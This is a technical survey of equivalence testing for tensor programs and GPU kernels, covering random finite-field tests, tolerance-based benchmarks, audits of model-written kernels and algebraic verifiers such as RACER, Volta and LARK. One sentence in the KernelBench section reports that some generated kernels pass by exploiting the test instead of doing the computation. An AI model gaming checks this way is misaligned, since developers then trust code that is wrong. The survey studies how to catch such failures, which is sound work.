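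Suppose a candidate computes x² + y² where the target computes (x + y)², and both run modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. Their outputs differ by 2xy, which is zero only when x or y is zero. That is true for 201 of the 10,201 possible pairs, so one random test misses the error about 2% of the time, just under the lemma's limit of 2/101. The chance that three independent tests all miss it is less than 1 in 100,000.

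The modulus has to be prime. Modulo 6, the polynomial 3x has degree 1 but is zero for half of all values of x, because 3x is a multiple of 6 whenever x is even. The prime must also be large compared with the numbers in the programs. If two programs differ by 101xy, every test modulo 101 will pass. A high degree can also hide a difference. For example, x¹⁰¹ − x is zero modulo 101 for every whole number x, and the lemma's limit for it is 101/101, or 100%.

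### From hash codes to neural networks

Programmers used random evaluation well before Mirage. In *Hash-Coding Functions of a Complex Variable* (1964), Martin assigned each mathematical expression a hash code, a number computed in a finite field such as the integers modulo a prime. Comparing the codes of two expressions often showed with high probability whether they were equivalent. He discussed using this method in a program for algebraic simplification, and later published *Determining the equivalence of algebraic expressions by hash coding* (1971).

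In the late 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a random test for matrix products. It checks whether C = AB by drawing a vector r whose entries are 0 or 1 with equal probability and comparing A(Br) with Cr. If AB − C has a nonzero entry in column j, then for any choice of r's other entries, at most one of the two values of its jth entry makes A(Br) equal Cr, so a test misses the error with probability at most 1/2. This is the lemma with d = 1 and |S| = 2. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, one test takes about 3 million multiplications, whereas the schoolbook product takes a billion. Twenty tests reduce the chance of missing an error to less than one in a million.

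Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton published their version of the lemma in 1978 in *A probabilistic remark on algebraic program testing*. Richard Zippel and Jack Schwartz each found it independently and published it within the next two years.

Gaston Gonnet brought random evaluation to the computer algebra system Maple. He wrote *Determining Equivalence of Expressions in Random Polynomial Time* (1984), a follow-up called *New results for random determination of equivalence of expressions* (1986), and Maple's `testeq` routine. Monagan, in *Improving "testeq"*, gives this example:

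exp(2x)·x(x − 1) − exp(x)²·(x² − x).

The routine replaces the variables with random numbers, computes modulo a prime, and correctly reports that the expression is zero. Monagan also proposed extensions to handle square roots and trigonometric functions properly. Square roots are difficult because, modulo 7 for example, the number 2 has two roots (3 and 4) and the number 3 has none.

`testeq` returns FAIL when it cannot decide whether two expressions are equivalent. According to Maplesoft's help page *FAIL*, an `if` statement treats this value as false. A program that used `testeq` directly as a condition would therefore count undecided pairs as mismatches, which could produce false negatives.

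PET, a neural-network compiler from 2021, applied the lemma to tensor programs, which compute with arrays of numbers. *Identity Testing for Circuits with Exponentiation Gates* (Li and Wu, 2025) explains that PET could do this only for parts of a network without nonlinear functions such as exponentials. Mirage's test had to allow exponentials because language models use them throughout.

### One test with two primes

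*A Multi-Level Superoptimizer for Tensor Programs* (2024) introduced Mirage, a superoptimizer. Superoptimizers search many possible programs for a faster one that computes the same function. Mirage varies both the mathematics and how a graphics processor (GPU) divides the work among its threads, so it can produce entirely new GPU programs.

One simple saving arises in attention, the operation a language model uses to combine information from different words. Attention takes a weighted average of values, with weights that depend on scores. For scores s and t and values v and w, a program can compute the weights first:

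(eˢ/(eˢ + eᵗ))·v + (eᵗ/(eˢ + eᵗ))·w.

A faster program divides only once, at the end:

(eˢv + eᵗw)/(eˢ + eᵗ).

In floating-point arithmetic, the results of two equivalent programs can differ in their last digits. Arithmetic modulo a prime has no rounding, so the results agree exactly and the test needs no tolerance. Dividing by 8 modulo 11, for instance, means multiplying by 7, because 8 × 7 = 56 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11.

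Exponentials are harder, because there is no number e modulo 11. The test replaces eˣ with aˣ for some whole number a, but it has to preserve the rule eˣ⁺ʸ = eˣeʸ. If a = 3, the powers modulo 11 are 3, 9, 5, 4 and 1, and then they repeat. For x = 6 and y = 7, the product 3⁶ × 3⁷ is 3 × 9 = 27, or 5 modulo 11. If the test also reduced the exponent modulo 11, x + y = 13 would become 2, and 3² is 9, which breaks the rule. Because the powers repeat every five steps, the test has to reduce the exponent modulo 5 instead. Then 13 becomes 3, and 3³ = 27, which is also 5 modulo 11.

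Mirage therefore uses two primes, p for ordinary values and q for exponents, chosen so that q divides p − 1. Each input receives two random values, one modulo p and one modulo q, and the program computes with both. An exponential raises a base to the value modulo q and returns the result modulo p.

Suppose we test the two attention programs with p = 11, q = 5 and a = 3. Let the scores be 1 and 3 modulo 5, and the values 2 and 6 modulo 11. The exponentials are 3 and 5, which sum to 8.

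| Program | Calculation modulo 11 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Divides first | weights 3 × 7 = 10 and 5 × 7 = 2, then 10 × 2 + 2 × 6 = 32 | 10 |
| Divides last | 3 × 2 + 5 × 6 = 36 = 3, then 3 × 7 = 21 | 10 |
| Faulty: divides only the first term | 3 × 2 × 7 + 5 × 6 = 72 | 6 |

The first two programs agree, and the test rejects the third.

An exponential returns only a value modulo p, which cannot be used as the exponent of another exponential. The guarantee therefore covers only programs with at most one exponential on any path from an input to an output. All other operations must be divisions or multilinear operations, such as sums, products and matrix multiplication. These conditions include attention but exclude a program that computes e raised to the power eˣ.

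### How many tests the theorems require

The difference between two qualifying programs can be written as a single fraction whose numerator is a sum of k terms, each a polynomial multiplied by an exponential. If the programs are equivalent, this sum is also zero in the finite fields, so they always pass.

If they are not equivalent, Theorem 2 of *A Multi-Level Superoptimizer for Tensor Programs* limits the probability that one test accepts them to

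1 − 1/k + o(1/k),

where o(1/k) is a correction that shrinks faster than 1/k. For k = 4 the limit is about 75%, far weaker than the 2% in the polynomial example.

Exponentials weaken the bound because their finite-field substitutes can cancel. Li and Wu first consider an ideal computer with exact real numbers, where a sum of different rational powers of e with nonzero rational coefficients is never zero. One test on numbers drawn at random from a set S then misses a difference between the programs with probability at most 8dk²/|S|. With k = 4, d = 2 and a billion numbers in S, that is about one in four million.

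In a finite field, powers of a can cancel even when powers of e cannot. For every real x, the sum

1 + eˣ + e²ˣ + e³ˣ + e⁴ˣ

is greater than 1. With p = 11, a = 3 and x = 1, it becomes 1 + 3 + 9 + 5 + 4 = 22, which is 0 modulo 11. There are five possible values of a and five of x, and the sum is zero for 16 of the 25 combinations. A program that computed this sum would therefore pass as equivalent to one that always returned 0 in 64% of tests.

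Li and Wu give a short proof of the 1 − 1/k limit. Once random values have replaced the inputs, the difference between the programs usually has the form

β₁a^α₁ + … + βₖa^αₖ,

with nonzero coefficients, different exponents and only a left to draw. This is a polynomial in a, so it has no more roots than its degree. But the degree can be as high as q − 1, and a has only q possible values, so nearly all of them could be roots.

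The proof lowers the degree by writing a as gⁱ. As g runs through the q possible values, so does gⁱ, and each exponent α becomes iα modulo q. With q = 5, for example, i = 4 turns the exponent 4 into 16, which is 1 modulo 5. For a random i, any one exponent ends up above (1 − 1/k)q with probability at most about 1/k, and Li and Wu use this to show that some i brings all k exponents below that bound. The polynomial then has at most (1 − 1/k)q roots, so at least 1/k of the values reveal the difference.

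Repeating the test makes the limit useful. The chance that n independent tests all miss is about (1 − 1/k)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−n/k). To bring this down to a chosen level δ takes

n = k·ln(1/δ)

tests. Theorem 3 gives this rate of growth, without fixing the constant factor. For k = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives about 55 tests.

Li and Wu also prove a sharper limit by using a result of Zander Kelley on polynomials with few terms. It replaces 1 − 1/k with q^(−1/(k−1)), plus an error term that is small only when q is large compared with dk². The table compares the main terms for q = 113, the value in Mirage's implementation:

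| Terms (k) | 1 − 1/k | Tests for δ = 10⁻⁶, from k·ln(1/δ) | q^(−1/(k−1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 28 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 75% | 55 | 21% |
| 10 | 90% | 138 | 59% |
| 100 | 99% | 1,382 | 95% |

Large values of k are realistic. By Li and Wu's count, attention over n words involves sums of n exponential terms, and comparing two such programs can produce more. They conjecture that if k is small enough compared with q, the chance of a miss stays below some fixed level under 100% that doesn't depend on k. If they are right, the number of tests would depend only on δ.

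### What the implementation checked

The 2024 version of Mirage ran a single test on each candidate, with p = 227 and q = 113. Its developers wrote that they had not yet added the check with the proved guarantee.

The theorem does not even give the 75% limit for a single test with k = 4 at these settings. It requires dk⁴ to be smaller than q, and 4⁴ = 256 is already more than 113. Li and Wu's explicit limit for complete programs is no help either. It is

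8dk⁴/q + q^(−1/(k²−1)),

which exceeds 100% for q = 113 even when k = 2 and d = 1. Larger primes would solve this. With q around 410,000, k = 4 and d = 2, the limit falls to about 43% per test, and 17 tests reduce the chance of a false positive to one in a million.

A single test can still be strong in practice, because tensor programs return many numbers. Suppose a candidate adds a 64 × 64 input matrix that the target subtracts. It passes the test only if all 4,096 entries of the matrix are zero modulo 227, which practically never occurs. If the sign is wrong for only one entry, the candidate passes once in 227 times, so about 44 of 10,000 candidates with such a fault would pass. Li and Wu describe Mirage's error rate in experiments as promising, which is consistent with most faults affecting many outputs.

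Small primes also create errors that repeated testing with the same primes cannot catch. Programs often add a small constant, such as 1/100,000, to a denominator so that it never becomes zero. Because 100,000 and 120 leave the same remainder when divided by 227, a candidate that added 1/120 instead would pass every test modulo 227, as long as the constant did not also affect an exponent. Li and Wu's theorem excludes this case by requiring q to be large compared with the whole numbers in the programs. A tester could also repeat the comparison with a different pair of primes.

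Division by zero is another source of false positives. In Li and Wu's analysis, a test passes if the result is undefined, so their method treats exp((x² − 2x)/(x − 2)) as equivalent to eˣ. The two are equal except at x = 2, where the first is undefined. If 2 is a permitted input, the programs are not functionally equivalent, but these tests cannot detect the difference, however many are run.

### Comparisons, changing sizes and rounding

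The theorem does not cover programs that compare numbers or branch on the result. ReLU, a common neural-network function, returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. But 100 and −1 are the same number modulo 101, so there is no consistent way to decide whether that number is positive. Mirage sends programs with ReLU to a separate solver, and the error bound does not apply to them.

Many attention programs also contain a comparison, because they subtract the largest score, M, from every score before taking exponentials. This keeps the exponentials from becoming too large. For scores s and t, the first weight becomes

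eˢ⁻ᴹ/(eˢ⁻ᴹ + eᵗ⁻ᴹ).

The factor e⁻ᴹ cancels for any M, so the weight is unchanged. A finite-field test could therefore draw M at random instead of finding the maximum. Two programs that agree for every M also agree when M is the largest score. But the test would reject equivalent programs that agree only because M is the maximum.

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) verifies a more complicated version of this calculation, in which the program updates the maximum as it reads each score. Its checker, Volta, runs the GPU code on symbols instead of numbers, derives a formula for each output, and uses algebra to decide whether the formulas are equal. This requires the array sizes, number of threads and outcome of every branch to be known in advance. If the code meets these conditions and Volta finds the formulas equal, the programs are proved equivalent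 over the real numbers, with no risk of error from unlucky test inputs.

Mirage's tests also need fixed array sizes. Some of its developers went on to build *Prism* (Wu, Padon and colleagues, 2026), which searches through families of programs whose settings, such as how the GPU divides the work, are still unknown. *Prism* replaces random tests with rewriting based on algebraic rules. It stores many equivalent forms of an expression together and checks whether the rules connect the candidate to the target. A verified program is correct for every permitted way of dividing the work, so the system can look for the fastest one without checking equivalence again. Prism's programs ran up to 2.2 times as fast as those of the best earlier superoptimizers, and it cut total optimization time by a factor of up to 3.4.

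Prism, like other checks based on rewriting, can fail to recognize that two programs are equivalent when the proof requires a rule it lacks. Mirage's finite-field tests, however, never reject an equivalent program in the class they cover.

Neither approach measures rounding error. In exact arithmetic, attention gives the same answer with or without subtracting the largest score. But a program that skips the subtraction can overflow on a score of 12, because e¹² is about 163,000 and the largest number in the 16-bit format that many GPUs use is 65,504. A tester therefore also has to run the candidate in the number format it will use.

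## GPU kernels written by language models: what random tests accept and algebra rejects

Developers usually test GPU programs written by language models by running them on a few random inputs and checking that the outputs are close enough to those of a trusted implementation. Unlike Mirage's test, this kind of test has no proved error bound. Several studies from 2026 measured what errors it misses or tried to replace it with algebra.

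A GPU kernel is a function that thousands of threads on a graphics processor run at the same time, each on its own piece of the data. To add two lists of 16,384 numbers, for instance, thread i adds the two numbers in position i. Threads run in blocks, and those in the same block share a small, fast memory. They can also wait for one another at barriers, which prevent a thread from reading a value before another has written it.

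A few dozen operations, such as matrix multiplication, attention and normalization, make up nearly all of a language model's computation. Programmers rewrite the kernels for these operations whenever a new chip, number format or programming language appears, because faster kernels make models cheaper to run. There is therefore almost always an existing implementation to check a new kernel against, usually a slower one in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

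### How KernelBench accepts a kernel

KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks from 2025, asks a language model to replace PyTorch code with a faster kernel. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, describes its check as five random inputs, all of one fixed size. The original tolerance, according to Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, was 0.01 in both absolute and relative terms. If the kernel returns x where the target returns y, the check accepts x when

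|x − y| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01·|y|.

The fixed 0.01 allows for rounding when y is close to zero, but it is far too large for operations with small outputs. For example, the softmax step in attention divides each eˢ by their sum, giving weights that add up to 1. For 16,384 scores from a standard normal distribution, the sum is about 27,000. A typical weight is then about 0.00004 and the largest is usually about 0.002, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass.

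A later version of KernelBench lowered the tolerance for 32-bit numbers to 0.0001. The test would then catch a kernel that returned only zeros, but not one that replaced every weight below 0.0001 (about 84% of all weights) with zero.

Some generated kernels also pass by exploiting the test instead of doing the computation, as Zhang, Nie and colleagues note in *LARK* (2026).

### Nine planted errors

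Sarkar built 24 kernels to find out which errors a stronger test would catch. Fifteen were correct, and nine contained a planted error of a kind that language models make when they copy a formula. One left out the factor ½ in GELU, a common neural-network function, another left out a square root, and a third overwrote a running total instead of adding to it.

The stronger test varies the input size and deliberately includes awkward sizes such as 1, 3 and 1,025. It runs each kernel on 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, computes the expected answer in 64-bit arithmetic, and uses an absolute tolerance set in advance for each operation and number format. With 30 runs per kernel and format, it rejected all nine faulty kernels and accepted all 15 correct ones.

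One of the planted errors appears only at some input sizes. Many kernels process data in blocks whose length is a power of two, so a softmax kernel might pad a row of three scores to four. The padding should be −∞, because e^−∞ is 0 and adds nothing to the sum. The faulty kernel pads with 0, which adds e⁰ = 1. For the scores 1, 2 and 3, the correct weights are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, but the faulty kernel returns 0.087, 0.237 and 0.644, which add up to only 0.968. A row of 256 scores needs no padding, so the error disappears. The faulty kernel failed 13 of 30 tests at randomly chosen sizes, 6 of 10 at awkward sizes and none of 10 at regular ones. In the formula (1 − p)ⁿ for the chance of missing a difference, p is zero at regular sizes, so running more tests at those sizes would not reveal the error.

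Sarkar then added a correct and a faulty version of FlashAttention, a fast way to compute attention, and repeated the experiment on five types of GPU. On all five, the test rejected all ten faulty kernels and accepted all 16 correct ones. This shows the verdicts do not depend on the hardware, but it adds little evidence about other errors, since the kernels were nearly the same as before.

The study also reports that a standard check with one fixed size passed all nine faulty kernels. This result is harder to interpret because the study does not give the check's tolerance or inputs. A check with KernelBench's tolerance would catch the missing ½ in GELU on ordinary inputs. At x = 1, the correct value is 0.841 and the faulty one is 1.683, while that tolerance allows a difference of only 0.018.

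The missing square root is a more plausible false positive. RMSNorm divides each number by the square root of the mean of the squares, and the faulty kernel divides by the mean itself. For 16,384 standard normal inputs, the mean of the squares and its square root are both within about 1% of 1, so the faulty kernel would usually pass. Multiplying the inputs by 10 would reveal the error, because the kernel would then divide by about 100 instead of 10.

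The planted errors also can't show how often language models make such mistakes, as Sarkar acknowledges. That requires kernels that a model actually wrote.

### An audit of accepted kernels

Shah and Shrestha audited 2,638 such kernels from the public dataset of Dr. Kernel, a system that trains language models to write them. The dataset does not directly record whether a kernel passed its correctness test, so they inferred a pass from a recorded speedup. Their verifier applies up to twelve tests to each kernel. These include changing the size and magnitude of the inputs, using lower-precision number formats, checking that repeated runs agree exactly, and adding infinities or NaN (the value returned for undefined results such as 0/0) to the inputs.

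The verifier found at least one violation in 62.1% of the kernels. Some violations depend on the chosen tolerance, but 39.5% of the kernels would fail at any tolerance, for example because they return an ordinary number where the target returns NaN.

How bad this is depends mostly on whether NaN is a permitted input. A ReLU kernel written with the GPU's ordinary maximum instruction matches PyTorch's ReLU on ordinary numbers, but it returns 0 for NaN, whereas PyTorch's returns NaN. Shah and Shrestha count this as a failure because the kernels are meant to be drop-in replacements, and replacing NaN with 0 can hide an error elsewhere in a model. Without the NaN and infinity test, the 39.5% falls to 8.7%. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who runs the kernels only on finite numbers.

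They also ran their own copy of KernelBench's check on the same kernels, and it accepted 93.7% of them, including 1,487 that the verifier rejected. Only 14 kernels passed the verifier and failed KernelBench's check. Lowering the tolerance to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers reduced the 1,487 by about 15%, to 1,263. Most of the disagreements therefore come from inputs and properties that the standard check never tests, rather than from its tolerance.

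Some of the verifier's rejections were wrong or debatable. Shah and Shrestha examined 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 to be clearly broken. Another eight had real errors whose importance depended on the tolerance, and seven fell outside the verifier's proper scope. The 31 were drawn from every category of failure, not as a simple random sample, so these proportions do not apply directly to all 1,487.

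The rate also varies between collections. Of 213 kernels from another system, the Sakana AI CUDA Engineer, 20.2% failed a test unrelated to numerical precision, mostly because they worked at only one size. Only one kernel failed the verifier's main test of numerical accuracy.

### Choosing a tolerance

A tester cannot simply set the tolerance to zero, because fast kernels add numbers in a different order and round differently. Shah and Shrestha calculate how much rounding to expect. For a sum of N numbers, their tolerance is about

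4ε√N

times the typical size of the result, where ε is the relative gap between neighbouring numbers in the format. For 4,096 numbers in 32-bit format this is about 0.00003, some 300 times tighter than 0.01. The same formula gives 0.25 for 16-bit numbers, which would hide many real errors.

Another approach is to set the tolerance just above the errors measured in kernels known to be correct. Sarkar tried this in a companion study, whose results Shah and Shrestha summarize. The test caught 82.4% of faulty runs, up from 73.2%, but it also began to reject correct kernels, in 20 of 1,882 runs.

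### RACER runs kernels on symbols

*RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) compares formulas instead of using a tolerance. The system translates a kernel and a target into PTX, a low-level language for NVIDIA's GPUs that several programming languages compile to. It then runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers. Each multiplication or addition extends a formula, and every output cell ends up holding an exact expression in the inputs.

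One of their examples comes from vLLM, a library for running language models. Some models encode the position of a word by rotating pairs of numbers. With c and s for the cosine and sine of the angle, the first number of a pair (a, b) becomes ca − sb. Some models pair neighbouring numbers, so x₀ goes with x₁, and others pair numbers from the two halves of the list, so in a list of four x₀ goes with x₂. vLLM used the second kind of kernel for a model that needed the first. The first output cell then contained

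cx₀ − sx₂ instead of cx₀ − sx₁.

RACER subtracts the target's formula from the kernel's and simplifies the difference with SymPy. Here the result is s(x₁ − x₂). If it had been zero in every cell, RACER would have returned "equivalent".

SymPy may fail to simplify the difference between two equivalent formulas to zero because it lacks a needed rule, so RACER also evaluates both formulas at specific numbers. With s = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the difference is 1, so RACER returns "inequivalent" with these numbers as evidence. It uses exact fractions, and for functions such as square roots it computes an interval guaranteed to contain the true value. It treats the formulas as different only if the interval for their difference excludes zero, so rounding cannot cause a false rejection.

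If this finds no difference either, the system passes the formulas to Z3, a solver that searches for inputs satisfying given conditions. Z3 can find rare inputs where the formulas differ, such as x = λ when one tests x ≥ λ and the other x > λ, and it can sometimes prove that no such input exists. If it does neither, the system reports "unknown".

Unlike RL4RLA, which rejects a pair as soon as the canonical forms differ, RACER uses algebra to accept pairs and exact numerical evaluation to reject them, because a proof of equality covers every input and a single exact counterexample refutes it. Of the 82 errors that Vu and Tan found, 35 appeared as warnings about memory or interference between threads. Exact evaluation settled 36 of the remaining 47, Z3 settled four and SymPy alone settled one. The last six stayed "unknown", and Vu and Tan found them by reading the code and the formulas.

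Formulas for large outputs take a long time to simplify, but many output cells contain the same formula with different inputs. RACER proves that the pair of formulas for one cell is equivalent, then reuses the proof for every cell whose pair differs only in the names of its inputs. For an attention kernel with 8,192 output cells, it needed 16 proofs and finished in 71 seconds. Checking every cell separately had not finished after ten minutes.

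### What RACER found in 2,408 kernels

Vu and Tan applied the system to 2,408 kernels from 41 public code repositories:

| Result | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent in at least one setting, with no sign of an error in any | 1,698 | 70.5% |
| Possible error | 197 | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 14 | 0.6% |
| Refused, because the kernel uses unsupported features | 499 | 20.7% |

The 82 errors were spread over 23 libraries, and 76 of them were new. By the time of publication, developers or independent contributors had confirmed 41 of the 76, and developers had fixed 29.

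The answer "unknown" occurred for only 23 kernels, about 1% of the total, and the table counts all of them as possible errors. Refusals were a much more common reason for having no answer. Refusals and timeouts together left 21% of the collection undecided.

Vu and Tan do not report how often RACER raises a false alarm by flagging a correct kernel as possibly wrong. Dividing 82 by 197 does not give that rate, because the 82 are distinct errors rather than kernels; several kernels can share an error, and one kernel can contain several. The 82 also exclude duplicates and new errors that Vu and Tan had not reported to developers. An exact counterexample can still be a false alarm if its input is not permitted or if the target itself is wrong.

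False positives are possible too. Each proof covers only one choice of array sizes and thread numbers, so an "equivalent" kernel can still fail at another size. The result also depends on the target, which was sometimes an independent implementation, sometimes a simple version that a language model had drafted, and sometimes the same kernel run with different settings. In the last case, the check misses any error that affects both runs in the same way.

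### Four blind spots of testing

Vu and Tan sorted the 82 errors by the main reason a test could miss them. They also judged which errors an ideal tester could find. This tester has an independent target and runs every possible input under the settings that trigger the error, but it compares only the outputs, within a tolerance. They compared the ideal tester with two existing tools, Volta and NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer, which checks for memory and synchronization errors.

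| Why a test can miss the error | Errors | Ideal tester | compute-sanitizer | Volta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a rare input value | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Depends on something the test does not vary | 11 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Affects memory the test does not inspect | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Smaller than the tolerance | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 52 | 40 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 82 | 47 | 18 | 9 |

The comparison favours RACER because the list contains only errors that RACER helped to find. Vu and Tan also reached the figure of 47 by judging each error, not by running a test. Still, the ideal tester is far stronger than any real one, and they judge that it would miss 35 of the 82 errors.

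An error in the library attorch shows how rare a revealing input can be. The function hardshrink should return 0 for every input between −λ and λ, including the end points, and leave other inputs unchanged. The faulty kernel leaves the end points unchanged too. With the default λ = 0.5, a test can catch the error only if its inputs include exactly 0.5 or −0.5. If the inputs are standard normal numbers rounded to 32 bits, each has about a one in 30 million chance of being one of these values. With 16-bit inputs, the chance rises to about one in 4,000, because far fewer different numbers exist near 0.5. The simplest solution is to add λ to the test inputs.

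Other errors depend on what memory already contains. A kernel in Triton-distributed adds partial sums to an output cell without first setting the cell to zero. If the cell already contains c, the result is s + c instead of the correct sum s. Fresh memory often contains zeros, so the kernel can pass every test and fail later in a program that reuses memory. RACER treats the cell's initial contents as another unknown, so it detects that the result depends on them.

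A kernel can also return the right output while corrupting memory outside it. One kernel in the flash-linear-attention library always writes 4,096 numbers, even when the output has room for only 64. The first 64 are correct, so the kernel passes a test that compares outputs. The other 4,032 overwrite whatever is stored after the output.

A suitable test would easily find many of the 52 remaining errors, including the wrong pairing in vLLM. The developers' tests missed these errors because the tests skipped the relevant case, shared the faulty logic or did not compare the outputs. In four cases, threads read and wrote the same memory without a barrier, so the result depended on which thread was faster, and the kernel could pass a test on one run and fail it on the next.

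### An error smaller than the tolerance

One of the six errors hidden by tolerance is in FlagGems, a library of kernels for language models. InstanceNorm rescales the numbers in each channel of an image to have mean 0 and variance 1. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds a small constant ε to the variance and stores

r = 1/√(var + ε).

The kernel later recovers the variance from r to update a running average. Since 1/r² equals var + ε, it should subtract ε. Instead it adds ε, which gives

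1/r² + ε = var + 2ε.

With ε = 10⁻⁵, the results are:

| True variance | Computed variance | Computed ÷ true | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00002 | 1.00002 | 0.00002 |
| 0.01 | 0.01002 | 1.002 | 0.00002 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000021 | 21 | 0.00002 |

The error is negligible when the variance is 1, but at 10⁻⁶ the computed variance is 21 times the true value. KernelBench's formula would accept all three rows, even with the lower tolerance of 0.0001, because the difference is always 0.00002. To reveal the error, a test therefore needs to include inputs with a small variance and judge small outputs by their relative error. A purely relative tolerance of 1% would reject the last row but accept the other two.

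The error matters most for channels with small variance. If a trained model uses the running average to normalize a channel with a variance of 10⁻⁶, it divides by √(3.1 × 10⁻⁵) instead of √(1.1 × 10⁻⁵), so the outputs are about 40% too small. At a variance of 1, they are practically unchanged. Vu and Tan warn that the error could compound over millions of training steps, but the running average itself would never be more than 2ε too large, because each value it averages is 2ε too large.

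Algebra detects this error easily, because subtracting var from var + 2ε leaves 2ε, which is not zero. SymPy settled only one error without help, a constant bias in FlagGems' running statistics, and it was apparently this one. The result also depends on the definition of a match. SRBench ignores constant offsets, so it would count the two formulas as the same.

### Volta: complete for a defined class

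Like RACER, Volta compares formulas. Driscoll and colleagues prove that it correctly decides whether two kernels are equivalent if they belong to a defined class. Kernels in this class must have fixed array sizes and branches, and memory addresses that do not depend on the data. Their formulas may combine polynomials with exponentials of polynomials.

To decide whether two such formulas are equal, Volta rewrites their difference as a sum of the form

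p₁e^h₁ + p₂e^h₂ + … + pₘe^hₘ,

where the p's and h's are polynomials, and the h's are all different and have no constant term. The sum is zero for every input only if every p is zero. To see why with one variable x, divide the sum by the exponential that grows fastest as x increases. All the other terms then shrink towards zero, so the polynomial that remains must approach zero too. Only the zero polynomial does that. Removing this term and repeating the argument shows that the others are zero as well. Volta therefore only has to collect matching terms and check their coefficients. Over the real numbers, exponentials cannot cancel by accident as they can in Mirage's finite fields.

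This is a canonical form that is sound and complete for its class, and it is also practical. Z3 could not decide whether three versions of FlashAttention matched a simple attention kernel, even when Driscoll and colleagues gave it the rule eˣeʸ = eˣ⁺ʸ. Volta proved all three equivalent to the simple kernel in less than three minutes each.

The threads of a kernel can run in too many orders to check each one separately. Driscoll and colleagues prove that if one order reveals no conflict between threads, every other order gives the same formulas. Volta used this result to reject three of the seven kernels in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial. Driscoll and colleagues assume that threads in a group of 32 always run in lockstep, which NVIDIA no longer guarantees.

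Volta also proved that four kernels written with language models were equivalent to their targets. One was a convolution kernel that a model had improved over 13 rounds and that ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code generated the other three, all for matrix multiplication. The four were chosen to test Volta, so they are weak evidence of how often generated kernels are correct.

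In practice, Volta covers less than its proof might suggest. In these experiments, it compared only the first block of threads in each kernel and assumed the others behaved the same way. It does not support square roots, which most normalization kernels use. It detected only nine of RACER's 82 errors, mainly because 41 cases contained instructions it could not run. In three others, the kernel and its target divided the work differently. For example, one kernel's first block wrote four outputs while the target's wrote one, so Volta had no matching set of outputs to compare.

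### LARK: proofs that Lean checks

RACER and Volta rely on their own software to do the algebra correctly. LARK, which Zhang and colleagues presented in November 2026, instead has language models write proofs that Lean checks. If a model writes a faulty proof, Lean rejects it, so the mistake cannot cause a wrong kernel to be certified.

The target is a mathematical definition of the PyTorch operation rather than another kernel. LARK first proves that no two threads can interfere with each other. A language model then reorganizes the hundreds of low-level instructions into larger segments, such as one pass through a loop, and proves that this version does the same as the original. A final proof shows that the segments together compute the target.

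Zhang and colleagues tried this on generated kernels for twelve single operations. The language model GLM 5.3 completed the proof for ten of them in PTX, nine in NVIDIA's CUDA and ten in AMD's HIP. Claude Opus 5.5 completed it for all five kernels that combined several operations, reading an average of about 107 million tokens per kernel. The failures appear to be false negatives, because the models ran out of attempts or budget without finding anything wrong with the kernels.

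The study also planted errors in nine kernels that LARK had already verified, making single changes such as replacing a plus with a minus or removing a barrier. LARK rejected all 42 altered kernels. This result is informative only because LARK had accepted the nine originals, since a system that never completed a proof would also reject all 42.

LARK also verified nine of ten kernels adapted from widely used libraries. It rejected the tenth, a softmax kernel, because one thread reads a cell while another may be writing to it. The kernel discards that value, so its output is still correct. The rejection is therefore a false negative if only the output matters, although the developers would probably want to know about the conflict. Most of the ten kernels needed small changes before LARK could process them, such as treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one, so the proofs for those kernels apply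 to the changed versions.

A Lean proof that a GPU kernel is correct relies on accurate definitions of the GPU's instructions. One definition described an instruction as computing eˣ when it computes 2ˣ. Zhang and colleagues found the mistake by comparing the definitions with a real GPU on random inputs. Had they missed it, Lean could have certified kernels that give the wrong answer.

LARK's definitions also treat memory as unlimited, so a write beyond the end of an array does not violate the theorem. The kernel that writes 4,096 numbers into a space for 64 could therefore in principle receive a certificate. RACER detected the out-of-bounds writes because it records the address of every write.

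### What exact arithmetic leaves out

All three systems treat the numbers in a kernel as exact real numbers. If they modelled rounding, they would have to reject almost every fast kernel. As a result, they accept kernels whose only fault is rounding.

Suppose a kernel adds up 4,096 ones and keeps the running total in 16-bit format. Above 2,048, this format can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which rounds back to 2,048, so the kernel returns 2,048 instead of 4,096. In exact arithmetic it is equivalent to a correct kernel, and all three systems would treat the two sums as equal, but it would fail even KernelBench's loose tolerance. In Shah and Shrestha's audit, 13.8% of the kernels to which the test applied failed to keep a 32-bit running total for 16-bit inputs.

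Exact arithmetic also has no NaN value, and NaN caused most of the tolerance-free failures in that audit. LARK excludes any calculation that would produce NaN, so a certificate does not cover how a kernel handles it.

The systems share other assumptions. They fix array sizes before they start, so a proof for rows of 256 numbers does not cover rows of 257. They also assume that the target is correct and that the software correctly translates PTX or source code into the instructions a GPU runs.

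LARK also runs an ordinary test on a GPU to check for rounding errors, and reports the test's tolerance next to the theorem. The test now only has to catch rounding errors large enough to matter, not mistakes in the formula.

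## EMERGE: execution suggests the matches and rewrite rules confirm them

EMERGE, which Zhan, Xia and Hu presented in March 2026 in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, checks whether two implementations of the same language model compute the same function. For example, Hugging Face's Transformers library provides reference versions of many models, and vLLM provides faster ones for serving users. The two versions should be equivalent, but they may use different operations, store the weights in a different layout, or combine many steps into one GPU kernel.

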